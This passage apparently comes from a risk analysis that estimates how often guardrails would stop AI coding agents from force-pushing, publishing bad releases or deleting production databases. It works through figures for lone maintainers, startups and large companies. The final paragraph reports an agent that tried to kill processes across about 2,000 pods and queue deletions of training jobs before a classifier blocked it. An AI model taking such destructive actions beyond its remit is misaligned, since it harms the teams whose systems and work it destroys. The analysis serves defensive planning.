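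The 14% figure is too high for a lone maintainer, because many of the protected repositories probably have rules that exempt their owners. Zahan and Williams also left out nearly 900,000 packages that no other package depends on, and those are probably less protected. Active projects, however, may be better protected than average. The true figure is unlikely to be above 30%, because even in the research software sample, which includes many projects with several contributors, only about 27% blocked both force pushes and deletion.

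The maintainer can often undo a force push, because Git normally keeps overwritten commits on the local machine for some weeks. A bad release is harder to undo. Datadog found that 60% of organizations run at least one dependency version that is less than 24 hours old, so a bad release of a popular package can reach production systems before its maintainer notices the mistake. On npm, whether an agent can publish a release depends mainly on whether it can find a token that bypasses 2FA, and no one has published how many maintainers keep one on their laptops.

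The closest rate for the startup comes from a different service, so the estimate is the 10% to 40% assumed earlier for databases created outside the AWS console. A small team with nobody to review such settings may be near the low end.

Startups on Railway differ so much from AWS customers that an average over both groups would describe neither. Railway refuses almost no deletion requests, but the owner can restore nearly every deleted volume within 48 hours. We can be much more confident in this estimate than in the one for AWS, because it depends on one documented default rather than on what thousands of customers chose.

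In a small company, the permitted share is probably close to 1, since the people who write the code often run the infrastructure too. Five developers with the habits assumed in the worked example would run 12,000 sessions a year. They could expect about three hard-to-reverse episodes in that time at the rate Tang and colleagues found for external systems. That rate comes from public projects and may not hold for a small company, but it is a reason to test backups before relying on them.

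Large companies have the most published data, but almost none of it shows how often an agent would be blocked from deleting a production database. Datadog's 2.3% figure measures the use of perimeters rather than deletion bans. Companies with a central policy team should do better than the 2% to 15% guessed earlier for all organizations, so we assume that 10% to 40% of them forbid deleting production databases and that the ban applies to the developer's role. At the rest, a deletion is blocked only if the database's own deletion protection is on, as it is for an estimated 20% to 65% of databases. The chance that a deletion is blocked is then 28% with the low inputs (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) and 79% with the high ones (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65).

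This calculation can combine a share of companies with a share of databases because it picks a company first and then one of its databases. It still assumes that companies without a ban protect their databases at the general rate.

Large companies also gain more from narrow permissions, because they can separate production accounts from the accounts developers work in. But they run far more sessions. A thousand developers with the habits in the worked example would run 2.4 million sessions a year, with 2,400 destructive attempts. If permissions and guardrails together stopped 99% of those, 24 would still succeed. A company of this size should expect some deletions every year and plan to recover from them.

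The measured guardrails don't protect everything an agent could destroy. Database deletion protection and branch rules, for example, don't cover running jobs. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Claude Code's classifier blocked the commands before they ran.
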